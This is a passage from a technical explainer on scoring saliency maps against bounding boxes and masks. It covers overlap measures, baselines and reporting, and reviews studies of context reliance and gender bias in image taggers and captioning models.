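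The same calculation has several other names. Arras and colleagues call it relevance mass accuracy and apply it to masks. Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues called it the rectangle relevance fraction in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025). They drew the rectangle where a necktie would be and made maps for the label "smiling", so a low value was better. The desirable score therefore depends on whether the box marks the thing the tag names or something the tagger should ignore.

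Mass inside the box makes sense only if no value in the map is negative. Integrated gradients, for example, can produce negative values. If the values inside a box add up to 0.6 and those outside to −0.2, the formula gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, but a share cannot exceed 1. Arras and colleagues first convert the three colour values at each pixel into one non-negative value. Because researchers have not agreed on how to do this, they tried ten ways and reported the best result for each saliency method and measure. Reporting the best result is reasonable when comparing methods at their best, but in a diagnosis it would let the investigator choose the conversion after seeing the result.

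A large box tends to contain more of the map's value simply because it is large. The outside-inside ratio in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) adjusts for this by comparing averages:

μ = (mean of M outside the box) / (mean of M inside the box)

A high value of μ suggests reliance on context. In the example, the mean is 0.55/12 = 0.046 outside the box and 0.45/4 = 0.1125 inside, so μ is about 0.41. Inversely, a cell inside the box has on average about 2.5 times the value of a cell outside it. The ratio of the inside total to the outside total, however, is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, which is below 1, so the term "inside-outside ratio" is ambiguous unless it specifies means or totals. Ratios also have no upper limit, so a picture with almost no value outside the box can have an inside-outside ratio large enough to dominate the average over a collection.

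Rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, uses the order of the values and ignores their size. If the box or mask contains K places, one takes the K highest places in the map and counts how many of them lie inside:

rank accuracy = |top K places ∩ B| / |B|

Here K is 4. The four highest cells are D3, B2 and the two cells with 0.10. Three of these lie in the box, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the value of the laptop's cell were ten times as large. Rank accuracy in effect sets a threshold for each picture that makes the salient region exactly as large as the box. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) describes a related measure, Top-K, in which the investigator chooses K. Top-K equals rank accuracy when K is the size of the marked region.

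Attention-IoU comes from the same work as the gradient of |s|. Serianni and colleagues wanted to compare a map either with a mask or with the map for another tag. The pointing game and ordinary IoU don't allow this, because they require at least one of the two inputs to be a plain yes-or-no region. Attention-IoU treats a mask as a map of ones and zeros. It divides each map by its own total, giving M̂₁ and M̂₂, and then computes

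Attention-IoU = Σ M̂₁(p) M̂₂(p) / Σ [(M̂₁(p) + M̂₂(p)) / 2]²

with both sums over all places. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that share no place.

In the example, the woman's box becomes a map with 0.25 in each of its four cells and zero elsewhere. The numerator is 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125. The denominator is the sum of the squared cell-by-cell averages of the two maps, which is about 0.152. Attention-IoU is therefore about 0.74.

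Attention-IoU uses a different scale from the other measures, so this score is not as high as it sounds for a map whose peak lies on a laptop. A map with all its value in one of the woman's four cells would score only 0.57, even though nothing outside the box would be salient. A map spread evenly over the whole picture would also score 0.57. Like ordinary IoU, Attention-IoU penalises a map for leaving out part of the object, so a score of 0.57 does not show whether the tagger uses context.

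The measures can give very different results for the same set of maps. *G-CAME* (2023) evaluated saliency maps for object detectors, which draw boxes themselves. With an occlusion-based method called D-RISE, the highest point lay in the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of the map's mass did. Most of the mass came from low values spread over the rest of the picture. Neither measure shows whether those values are noise from the saliency method or weak but real evidence from the context.

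### What changes a score when the tagger stays the same

The threshold has perhaps the largest effect. These are the scores for the example at four thresholds, each given as a percentage of the map's maximum:

| Threshold | Salient cells | IoU | Box coverage | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
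| 10% | 16 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The same map can thus support a claim that the tagger mostly ignores the woman or that it relies on her almost completely. Even a stated threshold can be ambiguous, because some researchers rescale maps by dividing by the maximum, while others also shift the minimum to zero. With a threshold of 0.2, the example has an IoU of 0.80 under the first convention and 0.60 under the second. For gradient maps, Boggust and colleagues set the threshold at one standard deviation above the map's mean, which is about 0.129 here and keeps the same two cells as the 50% threshold.

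*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) found that many studies of object localization fixed the threshold, usually at 0.2. But the best threshold depends heavily on the data and the network, and a method can score better at a fixed threshold merely by spreading its map more widely. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold and equal access to bounding boxes for tuning, none of five newer methods improved on class activation maps by more than 0.2 percentage points on average.

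"Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right" recommends scores that do not depend on a single fixed threshold. It uses the success rate at the best threshold when only boxes are available, and the area under the precision-recall curve across all thresholds when masks are available. The curve seems better for diagnosis, because picking the threshold that gives the most overlap makes each tagger look as reliant on the object as its maps permit, which can hide its reliance on context.

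For some pictures, no threshold will separate the object from its surroundings. Choe and colleagues prove that this happens when some part of the background is more closely associated with the label than some part of the object. Photographs of ducks, for example, nearly always show water but often don't show the feet, so a perfectly accurate map of the evidence would score the water higher than the feet. Choe and colleagues treat this as an obstacle because they want to locate the object, but an investigator looking for reliance on context would count it as a finding.

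The scores also depend on the size of the box. If the woman's box in the example were one column wider, taking in C1 and C2, the mass inside would rise from 0.45 to 0.50, but the IoU at half the maximum would fall from 0.20 to 0.14 and the inside-outside ratio from 2.5 to 1.7. Wang and colleagues saw that objects in ImageNet often fill most of the picture, so a map's mass can hardly fall outside them. They removed every picture in which the object took up more than half the area and tested on 500 of the rest. Grad-CAM's mass inside the box was 48.1%. That would show little concentration if the remaining boxes covered 45% of the picture on average, but clear concentration if they covered 15%.

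Background inside a bounding box, such as part of the laptop in the earlier photograph, also affects the score. *Analyzing Classifiers* notes that boxes contain a lot of background when the object is long, thin and photographed at an angle, such as an aeroplane during take-off. Suppose cell B2 in the example shows only the wall behind the woman's shoulder. A mask made of the other three cells would contain only 0.25 of the map's mass, and its IoU with the salient region would be zero.

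Coarse maps can make scores too low or too high. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, 2016) uses maps of only 8 by 8 cells for pictures 299 pixels wide, so each cell is about 37 pixels across. If a necktie fills a quarter of one cell and the map has all its value in that cell, only 0.25 of the map's mass falls on the necktie when each cell is enlarged into a flat square. By contrast, merging the cells of the worked example into four larger blocks turns its miss in the pointing game into a hit, because the woman's block now has the highest value, 0.45, compared with 0.33 for the laptop's block and 0.11 for each of the other two. Serianni and colleagues shrink the mask to the map's size instead of enlarging the map, which leaves fractional values along the edge of the object.

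Flat areas in a map create ties for the highest point. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied points lies in the mask, so a completely even map would score a hit on every picture. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that the tied area covered hundreds to thousands of pixels in maps built from patches. LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method that also scores whole patches, lost most of their advantage when a hit required a single pixel, drawn at random from the tied area, to lie in the mask. The leading methods' scores also moved closer together once every map had the same grid.

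When a picture contains several objects of the same kind, the investigator must decide which boxes to count. If the laptop in the example were a second woman, counting both women's boxes would raise the mass inside to 0.70 and make the pointing game a hit. Counting only the first woman's box would leave the scores unchanged, and the map would seem to show reliance on context when the supposed context was another woman. Wang and colleagues used only pictures with a single box for the label. Choe and colleagues counted a success if the predicted box matched any one of several. Requiring a map to cover all the boxes would be stricter, especially for Grad-CAM, which Wang and colleagues found tends to mark only one of several similar objects.

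Pictures without the object can also lower the average score, because their masks are empty and no map can overlap with them. Serianni and colleagues compared maps for an "eyeglasses" label with masks of eyeglasses and got a low average score because they averaged over all their test pictures, and most of the people in them wore no glasses.

### Baselines: chance, the image centre and the size of the box

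An overlap score means little unless it is compared with the score of a map unrelated to the tag. For the pointing game, the simplest baseline is a random point. Its chance of a hit equals the share of the picture that the box covers, which is 0.25 in the example.

For photographs, a random point is too easy to beat, because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. Always pointing at the centre of the image is a harder test. Ramanishka and colleagues ran both baselines on Flickr30k Entities, a collection of captioned photographs in which every noun phrase has its boxes. Their maps came from showing a captioning model one cell of the picture at a time and recording how probable each word in the caption remained. The scores are the proportions of hits in the pointing game:

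| What the phrase names | Random point | Image centre | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.318 | 0.647 | 0.601 |
| Clothing | 0.151 | 0.397 | 0.360 |
| Animals | 0.240 | 0.599 | 0.690 |
| Vehicles | 0.275 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| All phrases | 0.268 | 0.492 | 0.501 |

The maps do well against a random point in every row. Overall, they are barely better than the centre point, and for people and clothing they are worse. This is a problem for research on stereotyping, which mostly concerns tags about people. A study that reported only a 60% hit rate for "woman" would give the impression that the model usually finds the woman, even though always choosing the centre of the image would have had a higher hit rate.

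Maps that score lower than the centre baseline may still contain information, because the two could succeed on different pictures. An investigator can check this by separately scoring the pictures in which the box does not contain the centre. The centre baseline always scores zero on these pictures, but maps that match the person's position will still score hits.

Choe and colleagues used a similar baseline for thresholded maps. It puts a smooth blob in the middle of every picture and involves no learning. On ImageNet it succeeded on 52.5% of pictures, compared with 61.1 to 65.3% for class activation maps, depending on the network. On photographs of birds it reached 59.7%, and two-thirds of the training runs with randomly chosen settings did worse.

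Taggers often receive only the central part of a photograph. Cropping makes the subject larger and more central, which strengthens the centre baseline. Ramanishka and colleagues followed an earlier study in cropping the pictures for one of their comparisons, and they warn that this inherently improves the scores. Overlap scores from cropped and uncropped pictures are therefore not comparable.

For measures that use the whole map, the natural baseline is an even map, which has the same value everywhere. Its scores in the example, with ties broken at random, are as follows:

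| Measure | Worked map | Even map |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | miss | 0.25 |
| Mass inside the box | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Box coverage | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Share of the salient region inside the box | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Inside-outside ratio of means | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Attention-IoU | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The worked map has a lower IoU than an even map, which contains no information, but its rank accuracy is three times as high. The even map's Attention-IoU also rises steeply with the size of the region. If the box covers a share a of the picture, the even map scores 4a / (1 + 3a), which is 0.31 for a tenth of the picture and 0.80 for half of it. A raw Attention-IoU of 0.6 would therefore be strong evidence of concentration on a small feature such as a mouth, but no evidence of concentration on a person who fills half the frame. The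 measure stays the same when map and mask grow together, as Serianni and colleagues intended, but scores for large and small features are still not comparable.

### What to report with an overlap score

All of this has to accompany the number if readers are to interpret it:

- Which pictures the average covers. It matters whether they include wrong tags and tags the tagger withheld, and whether anyone cropped them. Boggust and colleagues sort pictures by whether the model was right as well as by overlap, which separates correct answers that seem to rely on context from wrong ones.
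- How the investigator made the maps, including the layer, the size of the grid before enlargement and the treatment of negative values.
- What the region contains, whether it is a box or a mask, what share of the picture it covers, and what happens when there are several objects.
- The formula, since the names vary, with any threshold, rescaling, tolerance or rule for ties.
- The score of an even map or a random point on the same pictures, and that of the image centre.

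The choice of region also needs a reason. The region for "woman" is fairly obvious, but the region for "nurse" could be the face, the uniform, the whole person, or the person and the equipment around them. Arras and colleagues faced a similar problem with questions about computer-made scenes of coloured shapes, where several objects may bear on the answer. For each complex question they drew three masks, from narrow to broad, and a fourth that covered every object in the scene. The plain background in these scenes carries no information, so a map that highlights it is wrong. The background of a photograph may carry information, but scoring a tag against several regions would at least show how far the result depends on the region chosen.

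For the picture of the woman and her laptop, an adequate report could be short: "The box contains 0.45 of the map's mass, against 0.25 for an even map. We computed the map with Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, which gives 4 by 4 cells. The box is one hand-drawn rectangle covering a quarter of the uncropped picture. The model applied the tag correctly, and the map's highest point is outside the box."

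## What have overlap measurements found about taggers?

The earliest overlap studies tested whether the map for a tag highlights the tagged object. Later ones compared taggers with each other, on the assumption that a tagger whose maps miss the object relies on context and will make more errors. Maps for correct tags highlight the object more often than chance would predict, but the margin depends heavily on how researchers make the maps. The link between missing the object and making errors is strong in artificial pictures, weaker in captions, and hard to find in photographs of faces.

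### Taggers trained without boxes

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, where they introduced the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues tested multi-label networks on COCO and on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 object categories. They retrained only the output layer of each network, using labels that gave no positions. They then made a map for every category present in a picture, whether or not the network would have applied that label itself. These are the average hit rates over categories, in per cent, for one network, GoogleNet:

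| Map | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Deconvolution | 74.3 | 49.4 | 35.7 | 27.9 |
| Pixel gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

In the difficult pictures, the object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. Deconvolution is a variant of the pixel gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' own method, which passes the tag score down through positive connections only and subtracts a second map made for the opposite of the tag. All the rates count a miss of up to 15 pixels as a hit.

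Every method scores higher than always picking the image centre, so these networks had learned something about where objects are from labels alone. But on COCO, the rates for a single network range from 35.7% to 53.8% depending only on the saliency method. Another network, CNN-S, scored 43.0% with the contrastive method, almost the same as GoogleNet with pixel gradients. An investigator who saw only those two scores could not tell whether one tagger relied more on context or its map was less precise.

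Some misses seemed to come from the network. The map for "sink" fell on the tap in one picture, and the map for "skis" fell on the ski poles in another. Zhang and colleagues attribute both misses to the two objects usually appearing together.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a tagger with a vocabulary of about 18,000 tags, using some 6 million thumbnails from a stock photography site. The site's users had tagged the images with objects, scenes, activities and abstract concepts. For each noun phrase in 1,000 captioned pictures from Flickr30k Entities, they averaged the saliency maps for its words and used the result to rank boxes that a separate program had proposed around anything that looked like an object. The program's own ranking, which ignores the phrase, put a correct box first 10.7% of the time. Ranking by saliency maps raised this to between 21.5% and 28.5%, depending on the saliency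 method, compared with 25.3% for the dataset creators' published method.

Small objects were much harder. Pixel gradients put the right box first for only 7.6% of them, compared with 7.7% for the ranking that ignored the phrase, although the contrastive maps reached 21.2%. Results also varied with the kind of thing that the phrase named. This table gives the percentage of phrases with a correct box among the top five:

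| What the phrase names | Ranking that ignores the phrase | Pixel gradient |
|---|---|---|
| People | 36.1 | 65.0 |
| Animals | 50.8 | 70.1 |
| Scenes | 31.5 | 58.8 |
| Clothing | 30.1 | 32.4 |
| Body parts | 9.9 | 14.0 |

The maps clearly helped to find people but added little for finding their clothes and body parts. That limits their use for a tag such as "nurse", where an investigator may want to know whether the evidence is in the uniform or the face.

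A broader vocabulary raises a different problem, because many tags don't name an object that can be boxed. In *Understanding Infographics through Textual and Visual Tag Prediction*, Bylinskii, Alsheikh and colleagues (2017) asked 43 students to ignore written words and box every region that depicted a given tag in an infographic, a poster that combines icons, charts and text. The students found nothing to box for 119 of the 650 pairs of image and tag, or 18%. The proportion might be higher for ordinary photographs, since designers choose icons to illustrate a topic.

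For the other 531 pairs, Bylinskii and colleagues tested whether their system could find a region that the students had boxed. To make the saliency map, a network scores 3,500 random crops of the infographic for the tag, and each pixel receives the average score of the crops that contain it. This method uses neither gradients nor occlusion. The system then thresholds the map, passes the salient regions to a segmentation program, and proposes the best result. A proposal succeeded if its IoU with at least one student's box was above 0.5.

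Of the system's proposals, 15.2% succeeded, compared with 0.9% of random crops. Bylinskii and colleagues also tested a much stronger baseline, replacing their map with the output of SalNet, a model that predicts where people look, and keeping the later steps the same. SalNet produces one map per picture whatever the tag, and 10.9% of its proposals succeeded. Most of the system's success therefore needed no information about the tag. The system also made no proposal for 38% of the pairs, so it found a correct region for only 9.4% of all pairs.

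Even a perfect overlap score here would not have explained the tags, because one network chose them from the words in the infographic and a separate network, trained on image patches, made the maps. In one infographic that uses an iceberg as a metaphor for microblogging, the image network by itself predicted "travel" from the water and boats. The text network correctly predicted "social media", and the map for that tag highlighted icons of digital devices, which fit the tag well but had not influenced the text network's choice.

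### Context in PASCAL VOC

In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Lapuschkin and colleagues used bounding boxes to measure how much a classifier relies on context. They compared a deep network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, which describe a picture by the statistics of its small patches. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. Their measure, the outside-inside ratio, is high when the evidence lies mostly in the context.

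The Fisher vector classifier relied on context more than the deep network did. Its evidence for "boat" came largely from the water. Loosely drawn boxes or large objects cannot easily account for the difference, since both classifiers were tested on the same pictures and boxes. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the maps, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had to extend relevance propagation to Fisher vectors, and the two sets of maps come from different calculations.

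A ratio also does not identify which context the classifier uses. For "horse", a field and a photographer's copyright tag would both count as outside the box, and only inspecting individual maps revealed that the classifier was using the copyright tag.

### "Woman" and "man" in captions

Burns and colleagues made the fullest overlap measurement for words about people, in the study that includes the laptop picture. They selected COCO photographs whose human captions mention a woman and no man, or a man and no woman. The labels therefore reflect how annotators described a person's appearance, not how that person identifies. Pictures of men outnumber those of women by about three to one in this collection, so they drew a balanced test set of 500 pictures for each word.

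They compared six versions of one captioning model:

- The baseline has ordinary training on the collection.
- Balanced sees pictures of women as often as pictures of men during training.
- UpWeight receives a penalty ten times as large for errors on the words "man" and "woman".
- Equalizer has two additional training objectives. The confusion objective covers the person, using a segmentation mask, and penalises any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". The confidence objective uses the intact picture and rewards a clear preference for the correct word over the other.
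- Two further versions of Equalizer each leave out one of these objectives.

For the overlap test, Burns and colleagues gave every model the human caption and made a map for the gender word in that caption. The Grad-CAM maps had 8 by 8 cells. For the occlusion maps, they blacked out 32-by-32-pixel squares, which gave a 10 by 10 grid. They scored both with the pointing game, using the person's mask. The table gives hit rates, except in the last column, which gives the percentage of each model's own captions for the same test set that contained the wrong gender word. A neutral word such as "person" does not count as an error.

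| Model | Grad-CAM, women | Grad-CAM, men | Grad-CAM, all | Occlusion, women | Occlusion, men | Occlusion, all | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | 22.6 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 21.3 | |
| Baseline | 39.8 | 34.3 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 42.8 | 19.3 |
| Balanced | 37.6 | 34.1 | 35.8 | 48.5 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 18.3 |
| UpWeight | 43.3 | 36.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 | 45.5 | 49.8 | 16.3 |
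| Equalizer, confidence only | 48.1 | 39.6 | 43.8 | 54.7 | 47.5 | 51.1 | 10.1 |
| Equalizer, confusion only | 43.9 | 36.8 | 40.4 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 17.4 |
| Equalizer | 49.9 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 8.1 |

All the models do much better than a random point, and the full Equalizer has the highest hit rate with both kinds of map. But its Grad-CAM maps still peak outside the person in more than half of the pictures.

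The random point is also a weak baseline. Burns and colleagues did not report a score for always pointing at the image centre. In Ramanishka and colleagues' test, the centre fell inside the boxes around people about twice as often as a random point did. If the same were true of these masks, the centre would score about 43%, which is higher than the Grad-CAM scores of four of the six models. The models can still be compared with each other, because they were all tested on the same images, but their scores don't support a claim that any of them usually "looks at the person".

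#### Hit rates and errors

With occlusion maps, ranking the models by hit rate gives the same order as ranking them by error. Grad-CAM reverses two neighbouring pairs, putting Balanced below the baseline and UpWeight below the version of Equalizer with only the confusion objective. The gap in the second pair is half a percentage point, or about five pictures, which could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. The match for occlusion maps also depends on which version of the paper is used. Another version gives the confusion-only model an error of 13.9% instead of 17.4%, which would put it ahead of UpWeight in the ranking by error.

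UpWeight fits the pattern less well on the original, unbalanced test set, where three-quarters of the pictures show men. Its error there is 13.6%, the highest of the six models, compared with 12.8% for the baseline. Yet its maps hit the person more often than the baseline's do, and would still do so if the hit rates for men and women were weighted three to one to match that test set.

The explanation is that UpWeight uses gender words more often than the baseline, which gives it more chances to be wrong. The baseline leaves them out of about a fifth of its captions, while UpWeight leaves them out of 10% of captions for women and 5% for men. UpWeight misgenders fewer women than the baseline (29.8% compared with 34.1%) but more men (7.0% compared with 4.2%), and the unbalanced test has more men than women. The overlap test cannot detect the difference in how often the models use gender words,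 because it supplies the caption and tests every model on a gender word.

Equalizer's error is also low partly because it often omits gender words, using none for 30% of women and 36% of men. When captions of women do contain a gender word, it is wrong 42% of the time for the baseline, 33% for UpWeight and 18% for Equalizer. By this measure, UpWeight's error is now consistent with its hit rate, and Equalizer's is still clearly the lowest.

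Within a single model, though, overlap does not track errors. The baseline misgenders women eight times as often as men, but its maps hit women more often than men. Subtracting the hit rate for a random point leaves women slightly ahead with Grad-CAM (17.2 points compared with 14.8) but slightly behind with occlusion maps (20.2 compared with 22.9). Both differences are much smaller than the gap in errors. Equalizer raises the Grad-CAM hit rate for men by 11 points over the baseline but misgenders almost the same proportion of men (4.6% compared with 4.2%).

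One reason may be that these maps are made for the correct word. For a picture of a woman, they show where the evidence for "woman" is, even when the model writes "man", so they don't show what raised the probability of "man". Burns and colleagues report the same trends using the models' own captions, but only as a comparison between models.

#### The masks used in training

Equalizer was trained with the same kind of person masks that Burns and colleagues then used to score it. The training did not include saliency maps, so it did not raise the overlap score directly. But the confusion objective trains the model to have no preference between gender words when the person is masked out, and an occlusion map measures almost the same effect by covering one square of the image at a time.

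The two partial versions help separate this effect. The confidence objective needs no masks and by itself raises the hit rate over the baseline by 6.8 points with Grad-CAM and 8.3 with occlusion. The confusion objective, which needs masks, raises it by only 3.4 and 5.0 points. Most of Equalizer's gain of 10.5 to 10.9 points can therefore be achieved without training on masks.

In a further test, described in their supplement, Burns and colleagues filled each person's mask with the picture's average colour, leaving little more than the person's outline and the surroundings visible. They then counted the gender words that the models still produced. "Man" and "woman" should have been about equally common, but even the best model, Equalizer, produced words for men 1.98 times as often as words for women. The ratio was 2.87 for the confusion-only version, 3.45 for the confidence-only version, and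 higher for all the other models.

The two partial versions rank in the opposite order on this test. The confidence-only model has the higher hit rate with both kinds of map, but it prefers "man" more strongly when the person is missing. A map whose highest point falls on the person doesn't show how the model behaves when the person is missing. The preference for "man" doesn't necessarily come from the visible context, since a language model trained on captions that mostly mention men may write "man" by default.

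#### What the maps hit when they miss the person

Burns and colleagues also recorded which objects the Grad-CAM maps peaked on when the peak fell outside the person. For each object, they calculated the share of pictures containing it in which the peak fell on it, separately for women and men. Umbrellas, benches and suitcases drew the peak more often for women, and trucks, couches and pizzas for men. The average gap between the two rates was 0.12 for the baseline and 0.08 for Equalizer. For dining tables, the gap fell from 0.07 to 0.03.

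These gaps are harder to interpret than the hit rates because they lack a chance baseline. Suppose an object appears in 20 pictures of women and 20 of men, and the map has a 10% chance of peaking on it in each picture. Random variation alone would produce an average gap of about 0.08. Some COCO objects probably appear in even fewer pictures in a test set of 1,000, so part of the average gap, and perhaps part of the improvement, could be noise.

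The errors for pictures with particular objects give the tally some support. Burns and colleagues chose five objects or settings associated with women in the training data, including umbrellas and kitchens, and five associated with men, including snowboards and motorcycles. Equalizer had a lower error than the baseline for all five in the first group, including umbrellas, where error fell from 30.3% to 17.6%. In the second group, its error was lower for two and higher for three, including snowboards, where it rose from 7.3% to 8.1%. The baseline already made few errors in the second group, as one would expect of a model that tends to write "man".

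### Birds on artificial backgrounds

The amount of bias in photographs of people is unknown, so it is hard to check whether an overlap measure responds to it correctly. Serianni and colleagues therefore first tested Attention-IoU on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The network classifies each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training pictures, the proportion of birds on their usual background ranged from 50%, where the background is no help, to 100%, where the background alone is enough to classify the bird. The test pictures were always evenly mixed. Serianni and colleagues trained 20 networks at each level and compared their Grad-CAM maps with the mask of the bird.

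| Birds on their usual background in training | Worst-group accuracy | Attention-IoU with the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst. As the bias increases, both numbers fall and the overlap with the background rises. The same happened with EfficientNet, another type of network.

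Worst-group accuracy falls by 0.60, or 74% of its starting value, while overlap falls by 0.30, or 42%. These declines are not proportional in the usual sense, although Serianni and colleagues write that the fall in overlap "almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease" in worst-group accuracy. Overlap could still fall by 0.01 for every 0.02 lost in accuracy, but the two ends of the range cannot establish this because a straight line fits any two points.

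There is little reason to expect proportionality between accuracy and Attention-IoU, because they have different baselines. Guessing between two answers gives an accuracy of 0.5, so an accuracy of 0.21 means that the network usually follows the background rather than the bird. For Attention-IoU, the baseline is the score of an even map, which depends on the size of the bird. If a bird covered 15% of the picture, an even map would score 0.41, almost the same as the 0.42 of the most biased networks. Their maps may then show no preference for the bird at all, which is not clear from the raw score alone.

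The Waterbirds results do show that the measure moves in the right direction when a single bias dominates and the misleading evidence lies entirely outside the object. Serianni and colleagues also describe a failure the measure would miss. Landbirds over water might mostly be in flight, and a network could misclassify them because it had learned to recognise only perched birds. The saliency map would still highlight the bird even though accuracy had fallen.

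### Attributes of faces

The main part of Serianni and colleagues' study uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "Wearing Lipstick", "Wavy Hair" and "Male". They note that the "Male" label forces people's appearance into two categories, but they kept it because most fairness research on CelebA uses it. They again trained 20 networks, using a subset of the portraits with masks that mark the parts of the face.

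Serianni and colleagues found no strong correlation between the overlap score and worst-group accuracy for the seventeen labels that have an obvious mask, such as the mouth for lipstick. Lipstick had fairly high worst-group accuracy but low overlap with the mouth. The close agreement on Waterbirds did not hold for real photographs, where each label is associated with many others. Low overlap did not identify which of these labels had the worst accuracy, though it could still be a warning about pictures unlike those in the test set.

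They then compared the map for each label with the map for "Male" in the same picture. A high score means that the network draws on the same places for both. The correlation in this table is between the network's predictions for the two labels, with the sign removed:

| Label | Correlation with "Male" | Attention-IoU with the "Male" map |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Moustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |
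| Wavy hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Blond hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |

Across all 40 labels, stronger correlation generally went with higher overlap. The lowest score was 0.63, for black hair. Maps of centred faces are likely to overlap somewhat whatever the network has learned, so it makes more sense to compare these scores with one another than with zero.

Lipstick is the clearest case of reliance on gender. Its map covers the mouth, but also the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, which are not needed to detect lipstick. The pattern is nearly the same as in the map for "Male".

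The moustache label shows why it is useful to break an average down by group. In pictures without the "Male" label, the overlap score between the moustache map and the "Male" map was 0.94. In pictures with the label, it was 0.84 when there was a moustache and 0.82 when there was none. Because Serianni and colleagues' maps show the evidence for whichever answer the network gives, the 0.94 score suggests that the network rules out a moustache largely by classifying the person as not male. For men, it has to rely more on the moustache itself.

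On its own, the high overlap between "Eyeglasses" and "Male" would wrongly suggest a gender bias. The correlation is low, and Serianni and colleagues suspected that the network was using different features in the same place, the frames for "Eyeglasses" and the eyes for "Male". They trained new networks for "Male", some only on pictures with glasses and others only on pictures without. With glasses present, the map for "Male" moved to the mouth, presumably because the glasses hid what the network had used around the eyes.

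### Blond hair and wavy hair

These two labels have the same natural mask and similar correlations with "Male", but blond hair has the higher overlap with the "Male" map, 0.72 compared with 0.65. The main difference is that the map for blond hair includes more of the area around the eyes and nose. To test whether the correlation in the training labels was responsible, Serianni and colleagues drew new training sets of equal size, in which the correlation with "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1, and measured the overlap again.

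For wavy hair, the overlap declined as the correlation weakened, with a Kendall's tau of 0.785. Tau is 1 when two quantities always rise together and 0 when they are unrelated. For blond hair, it was 0.007. Serianni and colleagues conclude that blond hair and "Male" may share a hidden confounder, an unlabeled feature associated with both. They add that rebalancing the training data, a standard remedy for this pair of labels, might not remove the bias.

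The experiment is good evidence that the label correlation does not explain the overlap for blond hair, but the hidden confounder is only one of the remaining explanations. Eyebrow colour is also reasonable evidence for "blond", so the network might use the area around the eyes for reasons unrelated to gender, which would be the same problem as with eyeglasses. Serianni and colleagues retrained networks to separate these two possibilities for glasses, but not for blond hair. They also note that annotators applied the "wavy hair" label inconsistently, which could make its maps less reliable and its lower score harder to compare.

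### Generative vision-language models

Researchers have so far used overlap scores for the newest taggers mainly to compare saliency methods. Li and colleagues, who developed TAM, match each word in a model's answer with the name of a masked object. They turn the word's map into a region with an automatic threshold and compute its IoU with the mask. If a name has several tokens, they keep the highest IoU. They also score words such as "the" and "is", for which a good map should contain no salient region, and combine the two results. The second score penalizes methods that highlight the object for every word.

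This procedure suits its purpose, but it would be a lenient test of a tagger. Keeping the best token gives long names more chances to match a mask. A tag for something absent from the picture has no mask to match, so the average excludes the wrong tags that an investigator most wants to explain.

Much of what these models write has no masks to compare against, including phrases such as "loose brushwork" and "Leonardo da Vinci" in *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps*. Without masks, the researchers could not use IoU to select the best token, so they averaged the maps of all the tokens in a phrase. They chose averaging by inspecting a sample of maps. Using the first token alone could miss the distinctive part of a name, and taking the maximum across tokens at each point spread the map too widely.

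*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares models with people rather than with the box. The researchers took 200 pictures and covered about a third of each with a soft-edged black patch, in three different positions. Sixty online workers and the models described the covered pictures, with each worker seeing only one version of any picture. The researchers compared these descriptions with descriptions of the intact pictures to infer which regions each description depended on. They count a spatial dependence error when a model and the workers depend on different regions.

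The approach works for closed models and for descriptions of actions or moods, because it requires only text. But its resolution is very low. A patch covering a third of the picture would usually hide both the woman and her laptop. People also use context, so a model could agree with them perfectly and still name someone's occupation based on the room they are standing in.

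## What can be learned by looking at what lies in the most salient region?

Overlap scores do not identify the evidence outside a tagged object, so an investigator has to find it by inspection. They choose some pictures, make a saliency map of each for the same tag, name what the most salient region shows, and look for something that recurs across the pictures.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a model that answered "tennis ball" when asked what a player was hitting, although its saliency map did not highlight the ball. They conclude that the model answered from context. This is worth following up, but one image cannot show how often the model does this.

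### The horse and the copyright tag

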